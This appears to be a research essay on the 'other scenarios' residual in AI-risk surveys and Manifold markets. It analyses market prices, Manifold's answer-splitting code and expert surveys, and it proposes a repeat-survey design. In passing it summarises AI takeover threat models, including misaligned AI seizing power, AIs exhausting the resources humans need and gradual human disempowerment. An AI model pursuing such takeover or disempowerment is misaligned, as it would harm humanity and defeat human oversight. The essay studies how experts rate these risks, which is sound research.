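Traders' comments suggest they used the catch-all in more than one way. On Manifold, someone who had just spent 50 mana, the site's play money, on it argued that capturing 20% of the possible value would be the hard part. The trader thought humanity would need to be lucky in ways nobody can currently imagine, which is a clear statement of recognized unawareness. Another commenter thought AGI might become a wise and benevolent god, and wrote that this could fit under the catch-all but deserved its own category.

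Readers of Yudkowsky's announcement, *Arguably the most important topic*, also described scenarios that were missing from the list. One wanted an option in which people treat AI systems well, grant them rights and win their cooperation. Another imagined safety testers demonstrating the dangers so vividly that world leaders halt development. The price of the "other" answer covers both scenarios like these and ones no one has imagined, as does the residual in a survey.

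### One residual in six saved copies

Six saved copies of the market page show how the price of the catch-all changed. The dates on which web services stored the copies are misleading. The number of people who have traded in the market gives the correct order, because it can only rise. The last column leaves out E and rescales the remaining prices to total 100%.

| Traders | Catch-all | Scenario E | Scenario I | Catch-all without E |
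|---|---|---|---|---|
| 553 | 8% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 559 | 8% | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| 578 | 12% | 1.9% | 9% | 12% |
| 582 | 9% | 1.5% | 7% | 9% |
| 585 | 8% | 33% | 5% | 12% |
| 593 | 16% | 1.3% | 18% | 16% |

Between the last two copies, the residual doubled from 8% to 16%, while E fell from 33% to 1.3%. Because the prices must total 100%, the other answers had to rise by a combined 32 percentage points or so, whatever traders thought of them.

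At 585 traders, the answers other than E totaled 67% on Manifold, and the catch-all, at 8%, made up about 12% of that total. At 593 traders, they totaled 98.7%, and the catch-all, at 16%, made up about 16%. E's collapse alone therefore accounts for roughly four of the eight points the catch-all gained. The rest came from traders favoring the catch-all over other answers, though they favored scenario I even more. Scenario I rose from 5% to 18%, whereas a gain proportional across all the answers other than E would have raised it to only about 7%.

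A fall in the residual can be just as misleading. As Manifold's count of traders rose from 582 to 585, the residual fell from 9% to 8%, but its share of the probability not assigned to E rose from 9% to 12%. The residual also moved for reasons other than E. In the earlier copies, where E stayed low, it was 8% at 559 traders and 12% at 578.

None of these changes came from splitting off scenarios, since the description refers to the same 15 stories in every copy. But the boundaries between answers shifted in July 2025, between the first two copies, when Yudkowsky clarified that E would not be the right answer if careful alignment work had produced the good outcome. Any such cases that traders had counted under E now belonged to another scenario or to the catch-all.

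The residual may have been much higher at the start. A reader of *Arguably the most important topic* sorted the scenarios into groups, added up their prices and subtracted the total from 100%, which left 22.6% for "other". The figure is rough, because the reader suspected that prices had moved during the exercise. The market's design may have kept the residual high, since traders could not yet bet directly against an answer and could lower an overpriced one only by buying all the others.

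### Adding an answer without changing old bets

Splitting a scenario off from "Other" in a market would change what people had already bet on. An earlier version of Manifold's published code handles this problem in the file *create-answer-cpmm.ts*, for markets that accept new answers and whose prices must total 100%.

A YES share pays Ṁ1 if its answer proves right, and a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it proves wrong. When somebody adds an answer, the code makes two changes:

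- For each YES share in "Other", the holder also gets a YES share in the new answer, at no cost.
- Each NO share in "Other" becomes one YES share in every earlier answer, but not in the new one.

Suppose a market on why humanity survived lists three answers: a moratorium on AI development, an AI winter (a long slump in AI progress) and "Other". Anna holds 100 YES shares in "Other", and Ben holds 100 NO shares. Someone then adds the answer "containment", meaning that people keep dangerous AI systems locked away.

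Anna now has 100 YES shares in "Other" and 100 in containment. Ben has 100 YES shares in the moratorium and 100 in the AI winter. The table compares their payouts in mana with what they would get if the code did not change their shares.

| Right answer | Anna, original bet and after conversion | Anna, without conversion | Ben, original bet and after conversion | Ben, without conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
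| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| AI winter | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Containment | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Anything else | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Anna bet that the explanation would be something other than a moratorium or an AI winter, and after the conversion she still wins in exactly those cases. Without the conversion, she would lose if the answer were containment, and Ben would collect Ṁ100 for an outcome he had bet against. A comment in the code gives the same reason, that old YES shares in "Other" should pay if either "Other" or the new answer split from it is right.

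If containment then trades at 6% and "Other" at 13%, Anna's holdings are worth 100 × 0.06 + 100 × 0.13 = Ṁ19. That is Ṁ0.19 per share, which matches the fixed-baseline residual of 19%. The displayed price of "Other" is 13% because it applies to the narrower category that anyone buying now would get. The conversion preserves the meaning of old bets, but the meaning of the displayed price still changes whenever an answer is added, as Yudkowsky warned.

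The code also treats every new answer as having been part of "Other". If somebody adds "a moratorium led by the United States and China", Anna receives 100 shares in an outcome her bet did not cover. If that answer is correct, Ben loses his payout, although he would have won under the original list.

The formula also partly determines prices right after an answer is added. The site keeps a pool of shares for each answer, and the price is the number of NO shares in the pool divided by the total. Suppose the pool for "Other" holds 400 YES and 100 NO shares, which gives a price of 20%, and adding an answer costs Ṁ25. The code gives the new answer a pool of 325 YES and 25 NO shares, so its first price is 25/350, or about 7%. "Other" stays at 20%, and the prices total about 107% until the code lowers them to 100%. The 7% depends on the fee and the pool, so it need not match any trader's estimate.

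The code also cancels standing offers to trade "Other" at a set price. This is sensible, since the people who made those offers had a broader category in mind, but with fewer offers left, the next bet can move the price further.

### Small bets and joke answers

A single trader can move the probability of "Other" a long way, even when the list of answers doesn't change. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* has three described answers and a plain "Other". With 27 traders and Ṁ2,595 of bets, "Other" stood at 13%. With 28 traders and another Ṁ121 of bets, it stood at 23%. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* equates 300 mana with $3 in another market, and at that rate the ten-point rise took about $1.20 of betting.

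The rules of the survival market also make its "Other" answer hard to interpret. Under them, "Other" could include, for example, a nuclear war that halts AI progress or a superintelligence that people keep confined. But the market's creator later decided that "benign superintelligence" would be correct whenever a superintelligence exists and humanity survives, even if the superintelligence has killed many people. A confined superintelligence therefore seems to fall under both answers.

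Yudkowsky's market is much larger, with about Ṁ370,000 of bets, but its individual answers have also been easy to move. One commenter on Manifold noticed that Ṁ3 would have been enough to raise an answer from 0% to 10%. The site showed the same total when the market had 582, 585 and 593 traders. It rounds the total to the nearest Ṁ10,000, so traders bet less than Ṁ10,000 (about $100) while answer E rose to 33% and fell back.

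Traders also have motives besides winning. One trader pushed the price of scenario K, in which a new and safer kind of AI overtakes the present kind, to 80%, and explained that the main purpose of the bets was to bring ideas to the attention of people who influence research. Others bet for amusement. The joke answer, which makes fun of arguments that list many separate routes to success, reached 3%. In a sister market on Manifold, where users can add their own answers, the answer with the second-highest price, at 14%, was that Yudkowsky finally listens to one particular trader.

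Traders have little reason to correct such prices. Someone who bets against a joke answer at 3% ties up Ṁ97 to earn Ṁ3, and Yudkowsky's market is scheduled to close in 2200. As long as the joke stays at 3%, the remaining answers, including the catch-all, must add up to 97%.

### Who decides, and who gets paid

Somebody must eventually decide which answer was right, and a commenter predicted that people would argue about this before any of the outcomes had really happened. Several scenarios could also contribute to the same success, and the creator of the market that inspired Yudkowsky's said the result might be a mix of answers. If Yudkowsky's market allows this too, a catch-all price of 16% could mean either that there is a 16% chance that something unlisted is the whole explanation, or that traders are sure something unlisted will get 16% of the credit. A separate market gave a 29% chance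 that Yudkowsky's would resolve "N/A", which cancels the bets.

Another commenter objected that dead traders can't collect their winnings. This matters less here than it may seem, because an answer can be right only if the outcome is okay, and existing people survive in that case. A trader choosing between scenario I and the catch-all can therefore ignore futures in which everyone dies. The long wait and the unclear result are more serious problems for this market.

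The objection is much stronger for bets on extinction. A comment on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* reports that people who bet against AI extinction call their winnings free internet points, because they would be dead if they were wrong. A market on how AI would kill everyone is even worse, because nobody could collect on any answer.

### Markets on bad outcomes

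Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes the closest counterpart to the 2020 survey, a market called "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" Its leading answer was a "slow squeeze" in which AI gradually monopolizes resources, and an engineered pandemic came second. Kendiukhov gives no prices and does not mention an "other" answer. *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)* announces another market, also without giving prices. That market covers seven routes to extinction, including an AI arms race and economic competition.

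A reader of Kendiukhov's post called such markets "mana-weighted polls". Suppose a trader puts an engineered pandemic at 50% and sees it priced at 20%. In an ordinary market she would buy, expecting to earn Ṁ0.30 on each share. Here, even if she is right, she profits only if the price rises and she sells before the catastrophe. Prices then reflect what people want to express or expect others to pay. Someone willing to spend Ṁ10,000 also has far more influence than someone willing to spend Ṁ100, whereas a survey at least counts each respondent equally.

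Some markets on bad outcomes have no residual. Kendiukhov also created a Manifold market on which organization would be responsible for an AI that wipes out humanity. Under its rules, several organizations can count as responsible if each of their systems was necessary, so the answers don't have to total 100%, and subtracting them from 100% would be meaningless.

When a prediction market has no "other" answer, the probability traders give to unlisted scenarios is hidden in the prices of the listed ones. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* offers five AI futures, good and bad, from a list by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If none of them fits, the creator will choose the closest one. A trader who expects something completely different must therefore guess which future the creator would consider closest and bet on that.

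A market limited to catastrophes that leave most people alive would avoid the payment problem, because traders could still collect. However, in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a writer who appears to be Yudkowsky expects most catastrophes of that size to kill everyone, and considers it fairly unlikely that AI would kill half a billion people and leave Manifold able to pay out. If that is right, the "other" answer in such a market would cover only a small and unusual part of the risk.

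## Surveys from 2023 to 2026 and whether the residual shrank

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 question. None of the main AI risk surveys since then reports what share of AI catastrophes respondents assign to "other scenarios", so the median of 20% is still the only measurement of its kind. It can't be updated until somebody asks the question again, unlike the price of an "other" answer on Manifold, which traders can change at any time.

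McLean (2024) and Field (2025) seem not to have known of a scenario survey newer than the 2020 one. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) pointed readers who wanted a more rigorous answer towards a survey of 135 people from a couple of years earlier, almost certainly the 2020 survey, which was sent to 135 people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) said that data were lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Field's own survey asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine general statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Someone who disagrees with that statement could be worried about any of several scenarios, so the answers don't give a share for each scenario.

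A commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* planned a more ambitious follow-up in which respondents would judge the likelihood of separate components, such as fast or slow progress to very powerful AI, and a software tool would combine the components into scenarios. With three or four possibilities for each component, there were tens of millions of combinations. This method can produce scenarios that nobody has written down, but only by combining components that have already been identified.

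### Three surveys with closed lists

Three other surveys asked experts to compare AI risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The third survey polled attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

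| Survey | Respondents | Risks on the list | Question | Catch-all option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance researchers, August 2020 | 75 | 5 scenarios | Share of AI existential catastrophes | Yes, median 20% |
| AI authors, October 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,345 rated the scenarios | 11 scenarios | How much concern each deserves over the next 30 years | None reported |
| International AI experts, September to November 2025 | 272 | 24 categories | Chance of each level of harm within five years | None reported |
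| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | Broad categories, such as misaligned AI takeover | Whether each should get more or fewer resources | None reported |

Respondents in the last three surveys did not divide 100% among the risks, so even a catch-all option would not have produced a comparable residual. The 2026 wave of LEAP doesn't provide one either, because it separated AI from other causes of catastrophe but did not divide AI catastrophes by scenario.

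In the 2023 survey, a researcher could rate all eleven scenarios as extreme concerns. The spread of false information came first, with 86% of respondents rating it a substantial or extreme concern. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations received one of these ratings from 73%. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and that the ratings don't distinguish these reasons. A high rating for false information therefore doesn't mean that respondents expected it to cause an existential catastrophe.

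The survey also asked about extinction, but subtraction doesn't produce a usable residual from those answers. Different groups of respondents estimated the probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from two causes:

| Cause | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

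The second cause is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Subtracting the means would put the probability of an AI catastrophe without a loss of control at −3.2%. With groups this large, the difference between the means is unlikely to be due to chance, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 edition of the survey. The likely explanation is the unpacking effect, since only the second description includes a mechanism. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organization also ran a 2024 edition, whose results were "coming soon" at the time of writing.

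The Delphi study had the most detailed list. Its 24 categories came from a repository of 1,725 risks, which researchers had collected from 74 earlier frameworks. Most of the 1,725 fit into the categories, but the repository could include only risks that someone had already documented.

Each expert judged only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, the worst of which began at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years, and the other six at least 5%. These probabilities total at least

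18 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 210%

The risks overlap and more than one catastrophe could happen, so subtracting the total from 100% can't give a residual.

Some of the categories are also broad enough to contain dangers that nobody has described. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from AI systems capable of deception, weapons development, persuasion and much else, whether the cause is malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction. An expert who expects something nobody has thought of could reasonably count it here, since it would probably involve at least one of these capabilities. The category received the highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5%, but the study does not show how much of that was an allowance for the unknown. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that not every catastrophic scenario fits neatly into their categories.

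Even a risk with its own category can be hard to rate. One of the 24 categories was harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale had no type of harm with AI systems as possible victims. Experts struggled to apply the scale to this risk, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts.

The leaders' survey asked respondents how to direct effort, not what they thought would go wrong. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly toward less effort on misaligned AI takeover. Someone can consider misaligned AI the most likely cause of catastrophe and still want additional money to go elsewhere because others already work on it. One respondent explained that their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected.

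A critic objected that the organizers had selected people with similar views and circulated memos recommending more work on human takeover. An organizer agreed that this could have had some effect, but thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

### What people describe without a list

McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked for the most likely way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The question was open, so the experts didn't have to fit their views into preset categories. The table shows where their answers would probably have gone on the 2020 form.

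| Answer | Likely place on the 2020 list |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over (seven people accepted this to some degree) | "Superintelligence" or part 2 of *What failure looks like* |
| AI takes over because a person told it to | Misuse or war |
| AI systems run the economy and confine humans to something like a wildlife preserve | Part 1 or part 2 of *What failure looks like* |
| Wealth and power become permanently concentrated | "Other", or misuse if somebody does it deliberately |
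| People stop trusting institutions that rely on AI, and the economy collapses | "Other" |
| A complicated chain of events that no simple story captures (four people leaned strongly toward this) | "Other" |

A closed list of scenarios would have missed much of this variety. One interviewee, Nora Belrose, gave AI takeover a probability of about 1% and extreme, permanent inequality about 5%. If she expected no other catastrophes, inequality would make up five-sixths of her total. A survey that offered only takeover, war and misuse would not have recorded her main concern.

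The four people who expected a complicated chain of events came closest to expressing recognized unawareness, but at least one of them had specific ideas. Alex Turner expected some combination of shifts in wealth, job losses and a gradual loss of human control. He could name the parts but not how they would fit together. "Other" could cover that kind of uncertainty as well as a danger with entirely unfamiliar parts.

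McLean often had to press people for any concrete story. A questionnaire can't press people, and an interviewer who does may get a story the respondent doesn't find very likely. Four out of 17 isn't a reliable rate either, because not every topic came up in every interview and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part.

A team at University College London used an open question to ask a much larger and more general group, AI researchers in over 90 countries, what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 answers into 50 topics. The topic percentages add up to about 137%, so some answers must have counted toward several topics.

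Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers, alignment and control in 4.0%, and disempowerment in 1.0%. Another 1.7%, about 63 answers, were broad or unspecified worries, such as "Unexpected negative outcomes". Some of these people may have been thinking of dangers that nobody has identified, and others may just have written a short answer. The 1.7% isn't comparable to the 20% from 2020, because this question asked for the greatest worry of any kind rather than a breakdown of AI catastrophes by type.

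The answers about misuse are more useful for interpreting the 2020 survey. Nearly a quarter of researchers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, but few explained who would do what. Karanam concludes that "misuse" can itself be a catch-all. It was one of the five listed scenarios in 2020, so some respondents may have used it for vague fears about what people would do with AI. If so, the residual left out part of their allowance for the unknown.

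Open questions have their own bias, because people mention what comes to mind first. Only 0.2% of the answers in the London study concerned geopolitics, including conflict between countries, whereas the median share for war in 2020 was at least 10%. The two groups answered different questions, and a researcher who leaves war out of a one-line answer hasn't necessarily dismissed it. The study team also had to assign each answer to a topic. This makes the boundaries more consistent than when every respondent draws their own, but the categories partly reflect the team's judgment.

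### Where the newer threat models belong

Writers have named or developed several threat models since August 2020. Survey respondents who already had one of them in mind had to put it under one of the six options. Giving that threat model its own entry would lower the residual only if respondents had put it under "other scenarios".

Andrew Critch's stories of multipolar failure (2021) involve many AI systems instead of one. In the "production web", companies rely on AI systems trained to maximize output. The systems gradually use up drinking water, oxygen and other resources that people need but machines don't. In the faster "flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months and divide the Earth among themselves.

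Output is easy to measure, so the cause of both catastrophes matches part 1 of *What failure looks like*. The outcome doesn't match as well, because humans die out in Critch's stories but lose "some influence" in the 2020 description of part 1. Part 2 allows for extinction, but it requires AIs that developers accidentally trained to seek influence. One could reasonably treat the stories as refinements of part 1, but respondents who read the descriptions literally would have put them under "other".

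A rough estimate from 2021 put the listed takeover scenarios and their variations at more than 50% but less than 75% of the probability that respondents had assigned, and probably closer to 50%. The three listed takeover scenarios alone accounted for about 49%. If the estimate is right, variations made up at most about half of the 25% mean for "other".

Gradual disempowerment, which researchers set out in detail in 2025, is harder to classify. As Saeri and colleagues summarize the argument, power is widely distributed today because economies, states and cultures need human labor, thought and consent. If AI replaces all three, strikes, consumer choices and votes may lose their force. Humans would permanently lose influence, as in part 1. But in part 1, the cause is AIs that pursue easy-to-measure goals instead of what people care about, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every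 AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

On a strict reading, gradual disempowerment therefore came from "other", at least where the AI systems follow instructions. Someone who focused more on the outcome would have counted it under part 1. The accumulative catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* fits "other" better, because the disruptions it describes need not involve AIs with the wrong goals.

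The publication date doesn't show when people first became aware of an idea. Some of McLean's interviewees were already talking about gradual disempowerment in 2023 or early 2024. A new entry on the list would change only the label for them, as it would for the economist who already knew the accumulative scenario.

AI-enabled coups (2025) are the easiest to classify. In this scenario, a small group uses AI to seize power, for example by having AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. This is intentional misuse by one or more actors, so it refines the existing misuse entry. The main exception would be respondents who associated misuse with terrorism or other attacks and put dictatorship under "other".

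### How the placement changes the predicted fall

As an illustration, suppose a respondent's beliefs stay the same between 2020 and a later survey. In 2020 she gives 16% to part 1 of *What failure looks like*, 14% to misuse, 20% to "other" and 50% to the remaining three scenarios. The later survey adds Critch's stories, gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups, which she has always considered 4%, 5% and 6% likely. Her new residual depends on which 2020 options she had counted these three threat models under.

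| Where they were in 2020 | Part 1 | Misuse | New entries | "Other" | Fixed-baseline residual, as an analyst would calculate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's stories and disempowerment in "other", coups in misuse | 16% | 8% | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| Critch's stories and disempowerment in part 1, coups in misuse | 7% | 8% | 15% | 20% | 29% |
| All three in "other" | 16% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 14% |

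The plain residual falls by nine points in the first row, stays the same in the second and falls by 15 points in the third, although she never changes her mind. The last column shows the result if the analyst reads the 2020 descriptions strictly, and so adds Critch's stories and gradual disempowerment back to "other" but leaves out coups.

That calculation gives the correct 20% only if the respondent had sorted the scenarios the same way. In the second row, the analyst adds back nine points that were never in "other" and reports a rise to 29%. In the third row, the analyst leaves out six points that were in "other" and reports a fall to 14%. The fixed-baseline residual corrects for a longer list but not for disagreement about what the old list covered.

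The three scenarios most plausibly belong between the first two rows. Coups previously fell mainly under misuse, Critch's stories mainly under part 1, and gradual disempowerment probably under both part 1 and "other". Adding all three to the list would then lower the plain residual by less than their combined share, perhaps by only a few points if people give them shares like those in the example. The drop could be larger because of the unpacking effect, or smaller if people come to expect more surprises.

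If a survey repeated the 2020 list unchanged, naming these threat models would not directly lower the residual, because respondents who had put them under "other" would still have to do so. The residual might even rise, since people who overlooked gradual disempowerment in 2020 could now think of it and find no entry that fits. New threat models therefore lead to different predictions for a survey that updates the list and one that keeps it unchanged.

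### What the record permits

The published surveys don't show whether the residual has shrunk. It was measured only once, in August 2020. Later surveys asked about concern, levels of harm or resources, and those answers can't be converted into shares of AI catastrophes. The absence of "other" from their results is not evidence that experts now consider the list complete.

Since 2020, researchers have written up some scenarios that fit none of the five descriptions well, and these probably account for part of the 2020 residual. A survey that added them to its list would probably find a somewhat lower plain residual even if respondents' beliefs had not changed. That drop would come from giving known scenarios their own entries, so it would not show whether people now expect fewer unimagined ones.

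The best later evidence on unimagined scenarios comes from McLean's interviews, in which at least four safety researchers still doubted that any simple story would capture what happens. Such doubts therefore persisted into 2023 or early 2024, but without similar interviews from 2020, we can't tell whether they had become more or less common.

Even a lower residual in a new survey could have other explanations. The survey might have different respondents. On a similar question about extinction, the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gave a median estimate between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the AI authors in 2023. Respondents might also have raised their estimates for the listed scenarios, which alone would increase the total risk and reduce the share for "other".

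## A repeat survey with comparable catch-all options

Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the 2020 question with some safeguards. The design proposed here, which nobody has yet tried as a whole, reuses the 2020 form, adds methods from questionnaire research, and asks respondents how much of their "other" answer belongs to scenarios they could describe.

### When a list leaves out people's answers

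The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested what people do when their answer is missing from a list. They asked some people to choose what they most wanted in a job from a card with five options, and let others answer in their own words. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports the results. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a similar experiment from 2008, in which voters named the issue that mattered most to them in the presidential election.

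| | List of five options | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Job: answers outside the five categories | 1% | nearly 60% |
| Job: a feeling of accomplishment, or the closest open category | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Job: chances for advancement, or the closest open category | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Election: answers outside the five issues | 8% | 43% |
| Election: the economy | 58% | 35% |

Pleasant work, good conditions and liking the job each made up about 15% to 17% of the open answers. People shown the card could have given one of these answers too, but almost nobody did. Many probably chose the closest option on the card. For example, "a feeling of accomplishment" is close to liking one's job.

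The 2020 survey was less restrictive because it offered "other scenarios" as an option and let respondents divide their probability among the options. Respondents may still have given the listed scenarios some probability that belonged to scenarios they would have described differently in their own words.

A better list only partly solves this problem. Schuman and Presser rewrote their card using categories from the open answers, but Kalton and Schuman report that the new categories covered only 58% of the answers people gave in their own words. An updated list of AI scenarios will probably have gaps too.

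Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes classifies people better than an open one. But Schuman and Presser thought surveys needed some open questions over time "to avoid missing new emergent categories" (quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, 2011). Researchers keep describing new AI risk scenarios, so the proposed survey asks for both probabilities and descriptions.

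### The questionnaire

| Part | Who answers it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Everyone. People who took part in 2020 see the 2020 list. New recruits see either that list or an updated one, at random. | Divide 100% among the scenarios and "other scenarios", assuming an AI catastrophe has occurred |
| Two boxes | Everyone | Divide their answer for "other scenarios" |
| Descriptions | Everyone who uses the first box | Describe each unlisted scenario and give its share |
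| Total risk | Everyone | Estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe |
| Old categories | Everyone who saw the 2020 list | Report where they had counted scenarios that now have their own entries |

The two boxes appear on a new page, after the respondent has submitted her main answer. The wording could be:

> You gave [X]% to "other scenarios". How much of this belongs in each box? If you can't assign part of it to either box, leave that part out.
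>
> **Box 1: Scenarios you could describe now.** They are not on the list, but you could explain in a sentence or two how each would happen. They may be published or unpublished. ____%
>
> Please describe each scenario and give its share. If it is a variation on a listed scenario or a mixture of several, name the listed scenarios involved.
>
> **Box 2: Scenarios that, as far as you know, nobody has yet described.** Out of every 100 AI catastrophes, how many would happen in a way that you could not explain today? ____%
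>
> You may give a lowest and a highest figure instead.

The economist and the engineer both answered 20% for "other", but the economist would now put 19% in Box 1 and 1% in Box 2, while the engineer would put all 20% in Box 2. A respondent whose 20% was only what remained after rounding the other answers could leave both boxes empty.

Ord could fill in his "other" and "unforeseen" entries himself, but a form for many respondents has to specify whose knowledge counts. The phrase "as far as you know" puts a scenario the respondent has never heard of in her Box 2, even if a colleague has already described it.

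Putting both boxes on the main list could raise the residual, because respondents tend to split their answers evenly across the options. In an even split, two catch-all options among seven would get 28.6%, compared with 16.7% for one among six. The separate page keeps the main question as it was in 2020, but respondents may still tend to put half of their answer in each box, so a 50–50 division is weak evidence about what they believe.

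Respondents should not be able to change their main answer afterwards. The form can ask what total they would now give "other" and store it separately. If many would raise it, the boxes probably reminded them of scenarios they had forgotten.

A repeat survey should keep the one-hour rule from 2020, because dropping it would change the main question. Respondents who skip "other" because of the rule still see the boxes and can enter figures in them. Researchers should report those figures separately.

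The wording of Box 2 needs the most testing. Respondents might enter the chance that an undescribed scenario exists, which could be close to 100%, instead of the share of catastrophes that would happen through one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* criticizes a similar confusion in a LEAP survey. One question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. A forecaster would have answered 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of panelists would choose a scenario.

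*Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* recommends test calls before the launch. These should reveal this kind of misunderstanding, because a tester has to explain what her 12% means.

### The 2020 list and an updated one

Pew Research Center advises researchers who want to measure change to keep a question's wording identical and ask it in a similar place in the questionnaire. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* links to a copy of the 2020 form, so a new team can reuse its definition, instructions and question order. The answer options should also stay in the same order, because people reading a written list slightly favor the option at the top.

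The updated list should include threat models published since 2020. A small pilot survey with an open question could suggest others. Its participants should not take part in the main survey, because they would already have thought about unlisted scenarios.

Each new recruit sees one of the two lists at random, so a large difference between the two groups' answers must come from the lists. The figures in the following made-up results are means, and every new entry was previously part of "other".

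| | 2020 survey | Repeat, 2020 list | Repeat, updated list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 25% | 22% | 13% |
| New entries | – | – | 16% |
| Fixed-baseline residual | 25% | 22% | 29% |

If the repeat survey had used only the updated list, "other" would appear to have fallen from 25% to 13%. With the 2020 list it fell only three points, to 22%, so the longer list accounts for the other nine. The fixed-baseline residual would appear to have risen from 25% to 29%, but it was 22% in the group that saw the 2020 list on the same date. The seven-point gap between the groups is the effect of naming the added scenarios. A later survey that uses only the updated list should therefore compare its fixed-baseline residual with the 29% obtained from the same list.

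To calculate the fixed-baseline residual, researchers should publish a table that matches every new scenario to an old category before they see the results, so that they can't choose matches that produce a striking trend. They can't count every new scenario as a former part of "other", as Manifold's code does, because some refine scenarios that were already listed.

Respondents who saw the 2020 list can help with this table. After they finish the main question, the form describes each new scenario and asks where they had counted it. Suppose 40% of them had counted gradual disempowerment under "other" and 60% under part 1 of *What failure looks like*. If gradual disempowerment receives 5% on the updated list, two of those five points count toward the fixed-baseline residual. This assumes both groups consider the scenario about equally likely. Some people will be guessing where they had counted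 it, and those who had never thought of it need a separate answer.

### How large a change the survey could detect

A small survey can miss a real change because the average depends partly on who happens to respond. For two independent groups of respondents, the smallest change that researchers can reliably detect is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means a real change of this size would give a significant result four times out of five.

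An SD of 20 points is a reasonable assumption. The average distance from the mean in 2020 was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the option. If answers follow a bell curve, the SD is about 1.25 times that distance, or 11 to 23 points. "Other" had the highest mean, so its SD was probably toward the upper end. With 75 respondents in each survey, the calculation is

2.8 × 20 × √(1/75 + 1/75) ≈ 9 points

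The mean for "other" would therefore have to fall from 25% to about 16% before researchers could be fairly confident of detecting the change. Listing recent threat models separately may change the mean by only a few percentage points, which a survey of this size would probably not detect.

Recruiting more respondents for the new survey would help only to a limited extent, because the size of the 2020 sample is fixed. Even with an unlimited number of new respondents, the smallest detectable change since 2020 would be 2.8 × 20 × √(1/75), or about 6.5 points.

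Researchers can do better by asking the same people again. Some people always give "other" a high figure and some always give it a low one. When researchers compare each person's two answers, these lasting differences cancel out, and the smallest detectable change becomes

2.8 × SD × √(2(1 − r)/n)

Here r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. It is 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second, and 1 if everyone changes by the same amount. The table again assumes an SD of 20 points.

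| Correlation between the two answers | 75 people return | 40 people return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.5 | 6.5 points | 8.9 points |
| 0.7 | 5.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 0.9 | 2.9 points | 4.0 points |

Nobody knows the correlation for this question. It may not be very high, since respondents in 2020 had little confidence in their figures. If it is 0.7, then 40 returning respondents would still be more informative than 75 new ones.

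Comparing respondents' answers with their own from 2020 also requires records that link answers to names. If such records exist, one of the three original authors would have to do the matching, because they promised to keep the answers to themselves. Without this matching, the repeat survey would start a new panel, and individual changes could be measured only once its members answered again.

People who return may also differ from those who don't. For example, someone who left the field because she stopped worrying about AI is less likely to answer. Returning respondents also can't represent people who joined the field after 2020. Researchers should therefore publish the results for returning respondents and new recruits separately.

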